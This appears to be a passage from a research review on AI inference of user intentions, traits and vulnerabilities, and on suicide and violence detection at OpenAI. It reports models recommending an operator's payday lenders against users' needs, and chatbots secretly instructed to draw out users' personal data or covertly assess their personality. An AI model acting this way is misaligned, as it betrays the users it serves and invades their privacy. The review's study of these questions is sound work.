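Random guessing among the four gems would score 0.25, so watching the player's moves alone was of little use, but adding the moves to the instruction helped a lot. Even a perfect observer could not reach 1, because some of the problems don't contain enough information to identify the gem. CLIPS matched the participants' average judgments more closely than most individual participants did, since the typical participant's correlation with that average was 0.85.

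CLIPS also gave useful help when the player's goal was uncertain. When a player asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both of the gems the player might want. An assistant can therefore sometimes help without correctly inferring the goal, if it keeps track of its uncertainty.

The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date. It was also not quite fair, because GPT-4V saw only a picture of the final position, whereas people saw the moves. CLIPS also had big advantages over an assistant in the real world. It had the complete rules of a small puzzle and a list of every possible goal, and it checked each goal in turn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this method fails when there are too many goals, and they left the ability to ask questions for future work.

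### Theory-of-mind tests for language models

A language model has learned from text how to make inferences about people, and it has no list of possible goals to check. Researchers have mostly measured this ability with psychologists' tests of theory of mind. In the best-known test, someone leaves a room, another person moves an object, and the model has to say where the first person will look for it. To answer correctly, the model has to distinguish what that person believes from what is true.

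Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on five kinds of test in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They wrote new versions of the published tests in case the models had seen the originals in training. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on false beliefs. GPT-4 scored higher than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories that involve things like misdirection.

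GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it was right every time. So GPT-4 could make the inference but tended not to commit to it. Llama 2 beat people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it simply tended to answer that characters didn't know things.

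The psychologist Tomer Ullman objected in 2023 that success on such tests is fragile. When the container was transparent, for instance, models often answered as if a person returning to the room could not see what was inside. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites this result and reports that most researchers are sceptical that language models have a theory of mind.

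Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT models did poorly on altered tests of this kind. But when they gave the same tests to 757 people, the people failed half of them too. A model's failure is also hard to interpret, since the model may track beliefs correctly and still not work out that someone can see through a transparent bag. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that attributes many of the errors to such gaps in knowledge of the physical world.

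A more serious objection is that a language model's answers about a person may be inconsistent with each other. Inverse planning uses one model of the person both to predict what someone with a given goal would do and to infer what goal someone probably has from what they did, so the two answers have to agree. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether a language model's answers agree in this way. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed on a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of actions often didn't match its inferences about mental states. A model with this problem can still score well on separate questions, but an assistant built on it could describe a user's goal correctly and then act as if the user wanted something else.

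### Whether models use what they infer

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The three questions are, in order, whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. A later version of the study added GPT-5.

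| | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models nearly always recognised that Mary couldn't know about the mould, but many then predicted her behaviour as if she did. Scores far below 50% mean a model is consistently making the same mistake, since guessing would do better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only somewhat. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, although the neighbour couldn't know about it.

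Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked much better. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on questions about behaviour, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether the behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on reasonableness. Much of the problem, then, is that the models don't use the inference unless prompted.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß found the same pattern in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), though only in small open models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged what people knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what they would do 28.9% of the time, which rose to 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for a model of the same name, so the details of the test can change these scores by about ten points, but the gap between the two scores is much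 larger than that in both studies. Worked examples also improved the model's predictions of behaviour but made its judgments of reasonableness worse.

Tests of whether a model can predict what someone will do require only a written answer. An assistant must also adapt its own behaviour to what the person knows and wants, which researchers call functional theory of mind. *EnactToM* (2026) measures this in agents that carry out tasks, and compares it with their answers to direct questions about mental states. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. On the standard tasks, it answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and completed 39.2% of the tasks. An agent can fail a task because it plans badly, and can evidently complete one without correctly answering questions about anyone's beliefs, so neither score can replace the other.

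None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it remains to be tested whether those models have closed the gap. This matters beyond assistance because theory of mind is also useful for persuading people.

### Incomplete requests and clarifying questions

Users often leave out something an assistant needs to know. The assistant can work it out from context, guess, or ask. To test this, researchers usually take a complete request and delete part of it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removed the object or its destination from household tasks, leaving instructions like "put a mug somewhere". It left other tasks complete, so a model that always asked would also make mistakes.

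Agents often don't ask the user for missing information, even when they can. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each, giving them incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through, after they had already taken many steps based on a guess.

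A low rate of asking isn't always bad, since an agent can safely fill in some missing details itself. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a mobile phone, and separates details they could find in the user's history from those only the user could supply. By default, even the best agent asked about only 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply. Only 60% to 77% of the questions that agents did ask were necessary. In the hallway example, a robot making both mistakes would guess when it is 72% sure and ask when it has already seen her pick up her glasses.

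The number of questions a model asks is also a poor measure of their quality. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) had three models ask about a person's hidden goals. Mistral averaged six questions, Qwen four and Gemma two, but fewer than 20% of Qwen's questions were purely about clarifying the goal.

In that experiment, another model, DeepSeek, played the person and often responded by listing every part of the goal. A vague question could therefore get as much information as a good one, and real users are unlikely to be so forthcoming. The benchmark in *When and What to Ask* (2026) avoids this with a simulated user that reveals only what the model specifically asks for.

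As in other tests of intention, the researchers decide what the user wants. A real person who asks for help choosing a restaurant or a holiday may have no fixed preference until they see the options. An assistant that confidently infers one before then may make the choice for them.

### Reading intent as a design aim

OpenAI has now made inferring what users want an explicit aim in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, because instructions don't cover every situation. The new Spec is organised around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent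 "the foundation of this approach".

A new part of the Spec deals with how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from it, in which a user who has mentioned her pregnancy in one chat later asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about a change of restaurant. ChatGPT should keep the pregnancy out of the message. A model that remembers more in order to infer what people want also has to judge more often what they would want others to know.

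The Spec also limits what a model may do with its inferences. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. When it expects that someone might not endorse their request on reflection, it should check with them. A model in an assistance game would act similarly, but the Spec's reason is partly respect for the user's right to decide, which would apply even if the model's guess were correct.

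Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes, so the Spec is better evidence of what the company is trying to build than of what its models do.

The assumption of a shared payoff is harder to satisfy in a commercial product than in theory. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, written before the October revision, commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. But the Spec also lets operators direct how a model behaves in their own products, within limits that OpenAI sets, so a deployed assistant has at least two parties whose goals count, rather than the one person in an assistance game. In the payday-loan tests, the models had no trouble identifying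 what the user needed, but most still recommended the operator's lenders.

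## Inferring traits and vulnerabilities from what people write

An assistant can often work out what someone wants from a single request. It can also use everything that person has written to it to build a profile of their age, income, personality or troubles. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

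People sometimes state personal facts outright, as when a user writes "as a single mother", but language models can also infer such facts from indirect clues. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

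Weak clues add up as a conversation or a stored history grows. Suppose someone's messages contain five clues, each twice as common among parents as among other people. If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds that the writer is a parent by 2⁵, or 32, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 8 to 1. But real clues overlap. Mentions of a school run and a packed lunch are closer to one clue than two, and a model that counts both in full will overestimate the odds that the writer is a parent.

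*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that people may not expect what their separate disclosures reveal in combination. A user's chat history can contain many disclosures to combine. The 1,252 ChatGPT users in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, donated an average of 162 conversations each.

### Age, income and other personal facts

Staab and colleagues had nine language models infer eight personal attributes from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. The researchers estimate that the models were about 240 times faster than human readers would be, at about a hundredth of the cost.

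These figures apply only where the text contained a clue. The researchers read the profiles and labelled them themselves, then used as the correct answers only the labels they felt at least "quite certain" about. That left 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160, 40 of them for income. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were correct. The study shows that GPT-4 could find most of what a careful reader could, but it doesn't measure how much GPT-4 could learn about a typical user.

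Anonymising the text helped mainly when users had stated the fact outright. After a commercial tool removed names, places, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest attributes, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on attributes of medium difficulty, which readers had to infer.

A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to find out a user's location, age and sex during a friendly chat. It was right 59.2% of the time overall and 67.9% of the time about sex, where guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers thought it would be unethical to try this on real people, so the "users" were other copies of GPT-4, instructed not to reveal these facts. Real users might reveal more or less.

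Zaman and Garimella had better ground truth, since their users had reported their own age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described themselves in these terms, then had the open model Llama-3.3-70B infer the three traits from the rest of 1,057 histories. On F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed cases and has a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender, so a long record isn't always necessary. It is unclear from the paper whether the model could still see place names, which would make the country much easier to guess.

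The model's explanations show that it tended to associate technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. As a result, it misidentified half of the women as men and got the nationality wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often labelling them American or British. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Relying on a stereotype can raise a model's average accuracy while consistently producing errors about people who don't fit it, who may then get advice or advertising meant for somebody else. People who do fit the stereotype lose privacy.

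### Personality

Most research on inferring personality uses the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers usually treat a person's own questionnaire answers as the ground truth and report how strongly the model's ratings correlate with them.

Computers made such predictions before language models could. *Toward Psychoinformatics* describes a study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues of more than 58,000 Facebook users, in which predictions based on the pages people had "liked" correlated with their personality scores at 0.29 to 0.43. In 2015, Wu Youyou and colleagues concluded that predictions of this kind were more accurate than ratings from people's friends. However, the computer had an advantage in this comparison. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*,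 its predictions came from a regression, a statistical model trained on people whose scores are known, and the friends had no such training.

Language models can infer people's traits from their writing without first seeing any trait scores. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users. The models' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.29 on average. Friends had also rated 68 of the users by questionnaire, and their ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.30. The models therefore did about as well as friends, though 68 people are too few for a precise comparison.

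How accurately a chatbot infers a user's personality depends on how it conducts the conversation. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with GPT-4. One version was instructed to secretly assess the user's personality. Its ratings were far more accurate than those from a plain assistant, and users found the conversation as natural and pleasant as one in which the chatbot was only getting to know them.

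| Text | Model | Correlation with self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook updates | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.29 on average |
| Chat, secretly assessing personality | GPT-4 | 0.44 on average |
| Chat, getting to know the user | GPT-4 | 0.22 on average |
| Chat, plain assistant | GPT-4 | 0.12 on average |
| Interviews | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek | 0.27 at most |
| Interviews | GPT-5 mini | −0.09 to 0.16 |
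| Interviews, after fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.14 to 0.72 |

The interview results come from two studies of the same 518 people, who talked about their recent experiences. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found that repeated runs gave nearly the same ratings, but the ratings were only weakly related to people's answers. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) got no better results from the newer GPT-5 mini.

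*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more positive conclusion. Seven commercial models rated people's personalities from video diaries or from recordings of them saying whatever was on their minds. The models' ratings agreed with self-ratings about as well as those of friends and family usually do, or better, and averaging the seven models worked best. The study had more than 160 participants, according to the University of Michigan's press article *Say what's on your mind*. The article opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your friends do, but later says that the study did not test this directly. The 2026 interview study suggests that the results may differ partly because people reveal more of their personality when they talk freely than when they answer set questions.

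Fine-tuning greatly raised the correlations. After GPT-4.1 mini trained on 414 of the interviews, its ratings of the other 104 people correlated at up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that scores improved as researchers tailored the model to the task.

The 0.72 may partly reflect differences between the groups interviewed. The interviews came from five projects, with firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, students and other adults, and the questions differed between projects. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model can score well by recognising who is a firefighter. Testing the model within each group would show whether this explains the result. The hotel-review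 collections used to test lie detectors have the same flaw.

### What a correlation of 0.4 says about one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.4 means the model's ratings account for 16% of the variation in people's scores. The following figures assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

- If the model only has to say whether someone is above or below average on a trait, it will be right about 63% of the time.
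- If it rates someone higher than 84% of people, its best estimate is that they are slightly above average. Their real score could plausibly lie anywhere from the 8th to the 99th percentile.
- Of the people it places in the top tenth, about 27% really belong there.

This is a poor basis for a decision about an individual, such as whether to hire them, but it may still be useful to an advertiser. If a company wanted to find the most anxious tenth of a million customers, picking 100,000 at random would find 10,000 of them, and using the model to pick them would find about 27,000. These figures don't show whether knowing someone's personality makes a message more persuasive.

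The questionnaires are imperfect too. The one in the interview studies has only ten items, and answers to its openness items agreed poorly with each other, which limits how well any model could predict the result. People's answers also reflect how they see themselves. In the Facebook study, the models' and friends' ratings of conscientiousness agreed more with each other than with the users' own ratings. Perhaps the users misjudged themselves, or the models and friends relied on the same misleading cues. Wright and colleagues partly avoided this problem by showing that their ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

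Stereotypes affect these ratings as well. Peters and Matz found that the models rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although women's own answers did not show this difference. The ratings correlated with people's own answers about equally well among women and among men, so the error appears when someone compares a man's score with a woman's. The study of chats found few differences between demographic groups, but the groups were small and all the participants were American.

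### Disclosed and inferred vulnerabilities

None of these traits is a vulnerability in itself, but people often tell chatbots about conditions that do make them easier to exploit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 31,222 real conversations that showed signs of moderate or severe vulnerability. Relationship and mental health problems were the most common, followed by material hardship and poor physical health. In the most serious examples, users described abuse, addiction or a financial crisis, which a model can recognise from the plain meaning of the text. Suicidal thoughts raise further difficulties because a missed case can be fatal.

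Few studies seem to test directly whether models can detect a vulnerability that someone hasn't mentioned. *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026) comes close. It had GPT-5 score Reddit posts on 15 signs of loneliness, and the model was 76% accurate on posts by 29 carers and 80% on posts by 31 other people. But it prompted the model to look for explicit evidence in the text, so it mostly tests whether GPT-5 can recognise loneliness that people have described. The accuracy figures also don't show how much better GPT-5 did than a program that always gave the more common answer for each sign. *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults* (2026) cites other work that tried to detect loneliness using speech, smartphones and a smart-home system.

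Ding and colleagues' study of adolescents' Instagram messages is a harder test. The models made mistakes about who felt supported, which suggests that they are less reliable when a person has not put a feeling into words.

Estimated income is only a rough guide to **financial strain**. GPT-4 was 62.5% accurate on income, its lowest score among the eight attributes in the Reddit study, and someone with a good salary can still be desperate to pay off a debt. Companies may have better evidence than chats. Among 212 Indian users who donated their Google and YouTube histories as well as their chats to Zaman and Garimella, searches revealed more about income and religion, while chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference.

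**Low knowledge** is similarly hard to infer from a person's education, since a graduate may know nothing about loans. GPT-4 was also only 67.8% accurate at inferring education. A user's questions are probably a better cue, because someone who asks what an interest rate is has shown that they don't know.

**Suggestibility** is different because people are unlikely to announce it. *Susceptibility to social influence predicts behavior on Facebook* measured it with a questionnaire and tested whether the scores predicted people's own estimates of how likely they would be to "like" a topic after a friend had done so. Even if the questionnaire also predicts real behaviour, a model would still have to infer the answers from ordinary text, which the study did not attempt.

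### What a model represents about its user

A chatbot may adapt to a user without being asked to profile them. When a user mentions Kwanzaa, uses slang such as "no cap" or asks about playground games, a model's recommendations can shift towards what it associates with a particular group, according to *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

Researchers use **linear probes** to look for an internal profile of the user. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which weighted combination of these numbers best predicts something, such as the user's age group. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. They lacked real conversations with labelled users,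 so they had language models write conversations for invented users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The best probes were 94–98% accurate on conversations held out of training.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that these scores are weak evidence that Llama forms a picture of the user. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the conversations, without any language model, was 91–98% accurate, so the probes may have picked up obvious differences in wording instead. Llama may still form such a picture, but testing for one would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the answer.

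Better evidence comes from changing the numbers inside a model and seeing how its answers change. When Chen and colleagues shifted a chatbot's internal numbers towards one kind of user or another, GPT-4 could match the answers to the intended users at least 93% of the time. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

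An artificial shift in a model's internal state may be stronger than any that occurs in normal use. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization* therefore measures the internal changes that ordinary cues cause, and finds that larger ones go with larger changes in the model's recommendations. Suppressing these internal changes worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, and that instruction sometimes increased stereotyping.

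A model's representation of a user can still be wrong. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a model that recommended items from written user profiles. The model's internal representations of the profiles formed neat groups, but these reflected the profiles' vocabulary rather than what people liked. A probe for users' favourite genre was less accurate (44.9%) than always guessing romance would have been (53%).

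Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed the probes' guesses beside the chat and let users correct them. In a test with 19 people, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. Guessing "adult, university-educated, female" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, largely because all 19 had degrees and at least 17 were aged 18 to 34. Averaged over all turns, the probes' guesses were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

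The dashboard was more useful for showing how the chatbot treated people. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and could see that the model had classified him as female. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day Maldives trip he had asked for to eight days. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see what the model assumed about them, although some found it uncomfortable, and several worried that advertisers might use it.

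### Reading emotions from faces

Some companies also track job applicants' facial movements during interviews. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) describes a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her co-authors that criticised this practice. They concluded that such software may detect how a face moves but not what the movement means psychologically. A scowl, for instance, can come from anger, concentration or bright sunlight.

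Later studies support their view that expressions vary with the situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors expressed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. People who judged the photographs also changed their minds about the emotion when they learned the scenario. How people read faces also varies with culture. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza of Tanzania perceive emotions in faces as theories of universal expressions predict.

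Other researchers have found more structure in facial expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of reactions from people in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. These results don't necessarily conflict with Barrett's, because with so many videos, researchers can detect average differences much too small to show what one job applicant is feeling.

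## Detecting suicidal or violent intent in conversations

A person's statement to a chatbot that they intend to kill themselves or somebody else is much stronger evidence of intent than any facial expression. Such conversations are also the best argument for having machines infer intentions, since a correct inference may save a life. But whoever reads the message must judge both whether the writer has this intention now and whether they will act on it. Psychiatrists have studied the second question for decades, with discouraging results.

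### Forecasting suicidal behaviour

In 2017, the psychologist Joseph Franklin and his colleagues pooled 50 years of research on risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and found that the factors predicted both only slightly better than chance. *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), a related analysis, collected 159 studies, which followed people for 9.4 years on average. A doctor can learn very little about someone's risk in the coming week from a factor that raises it slightly over nearly a decade.

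In 2019, Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed statistical models that combine many factors, and *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* describes what appears to be the same review. Most of the models scored at least 0.80 for overall accuracy, but in most, no more than 1% of positive predictions came true.

Newer models are trained on millions of health records. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found AUCs from 0.69 to 0.93. The highest figure came from studies that compared people who had harmed themselves with a selected group who had not. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models classified more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. Spittal and colleagues estimate that 6% of people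 flagged as at risk of suicide would die by it, and 17% of those flagged as at risk of self-harm would need hospital treatment for it.

These flags multiply the odds by 6.5 to 9.9, far more than a typical text-based lie detector's flags do, but the base rates are much lower. Among people a hospital has just treated for self-harm, 16% need such treatment again within a year, so a flag that multiplies the odds by ten would be correct for about 66% of the people flagged. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so the same flag would be correct for 0.1% of the people flagged.

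More elaborate modelling has barely helped. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, the best model for mental health patients had an AUC of 0.858. The 1% of visits it rated highest-risk included 18% of all visits followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, and 11% of these flagged visits were followed by an attempt. For a simpler model, these figures were 16% and 10%.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are no better than the older questionnaires, and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They would prefer hospitals to assess everyone who comes in after self-harm and offer them all follow-up care. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* presents the opposing case that a low predictive value can be good enough if the response is cheap. It cites an analysis of US primary care in which a safety plan and a telephone call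 were worth their cost if as few as 0.07% of the people flagged would die by suicide.

*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* describes a model that rates patients' risk of suicide after they leave the hospital. The 5% of patients it rated highest included 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days, and the top 10% included 79%. Only 1.6% of the first group and 1.4% of the second died by suicide in that time, so a high rating is a poor reason to detain someone but may be a good reason to phone them.

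A chatbot also has the person's own account of how they feel today, which most health records lack. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* tested models that combined patients' answers with their health records, in a group where more than one in ten attempted suicide within a month. The models could identify two thirds of the patients who made an attempt, with about 30% of their flags correct, which is somewhat more than twice the rate for the whole group.

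### From classifier to human contact

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of danger, including classifiers and models that reason about the text. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up over time, because a single message may look harmless even when a long conversation, or several, would not. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

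The first response is an automatic change in ChatGPT's behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to pass conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which it considers more consistent in applying safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). ChatGPT also offers local helplines, encourages the user to talk to someone they trust, and refuses to give instructions for self-harm. In the most serious cases, it tells the user to seek emergency help.

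Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which OpenAI assesses the risk against set criteria.

Whom OpenAI contacts depends on who is in danger. If a user seems likely to harm someone else, and the risk is "imminent and credible", it notifies the police. If a teenager with a linked parental account shows acute distress, it may notify the parents. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative in advance, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains:

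1. The nominated person has a week to accept the role.
2. If the automated system detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
3. Reviewers read the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. The message contains no details of the chat.

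A false alarm by the software alone therefore reaches the user but not the friend. This is the least intrusive way to bring in another person, because the user chose the friend and agreed to the arrangement.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts the number at over a million people a week, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

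OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, and that small differences in measurement matter when the target is so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users and OpenAI didn't correct for it, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%.

OpenAI also tested its models' replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader found that 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. Since OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, the failure rate in ordinary use should be below 9%. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

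These scores measure the quality of replies to conversations that OpenAI had already selected, so they don't show how many suicidal users the system detects. They also depend on what counts as a good reply, and clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The 91% therefore shows how closely GPT-5 follows OpenAI's guidelines, not how often a second clinician would approve. The scores also describe a model from October 2025, several versions behind those of late 2026.

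### False alarms at two thresholds

Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot in a week and that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, write about suicidal plans. The error rates below are assumptions that represent a loose and a strict setting of the same classifier.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other users flagged by mistake | 1% | 0.05% |
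| Real cases flagged | 1,080,000 | 720,000 |
| Real cases missed | 120,000 | 480,000 |
| False alarms | 7,988,000 | 399,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 64% |

If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, the loose threshold would require about 19,000 full-time reviewers and the strict one about 2,300. A service can use both. A loose threshold makes sense for offering a helpline number, which would only briefly irritate someone who didn't need it. The service needs a stricter one before anyone reads a private conversation or telephones a relative.

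Even a correct flag in this example shows only that someone has written about suicidal plans. At the general population's suicide rate of one in 10,000 a year, about 1,500 of the 800 million users would die by suicide in any week. Even if all of them had told the chatbot beforehand, they would make up only about one in 800 of the 1.2 million. Many of the others may attempt suicide or be in great distress, so a kind and careful reply is worthwhile for everyone flagged, but it would be a mistake to treat each of them as about to die.

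### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Violence against others raises the same problem, but the response is more often coercive. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died and 27 were injured, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of how OpenAI handled the case. Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and managers decided against it. The Republic reported that OpenAI's threshold was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company said it had not found credible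 or imminent planning. It contacted the police only after the attack.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government on 26 February that an automated system had detected the attacker's account and that staff had reviewed it for both a ban and a referral to the police. Detection therefore worked, at least for this account. The error was in predicting what the user would do, or in deciding how much risk justified calling the police. The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI found a second account, but only after the police had released the attacker's name.

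O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, since someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. It had started revising the criteria several months before the letter, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. O'Leary also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

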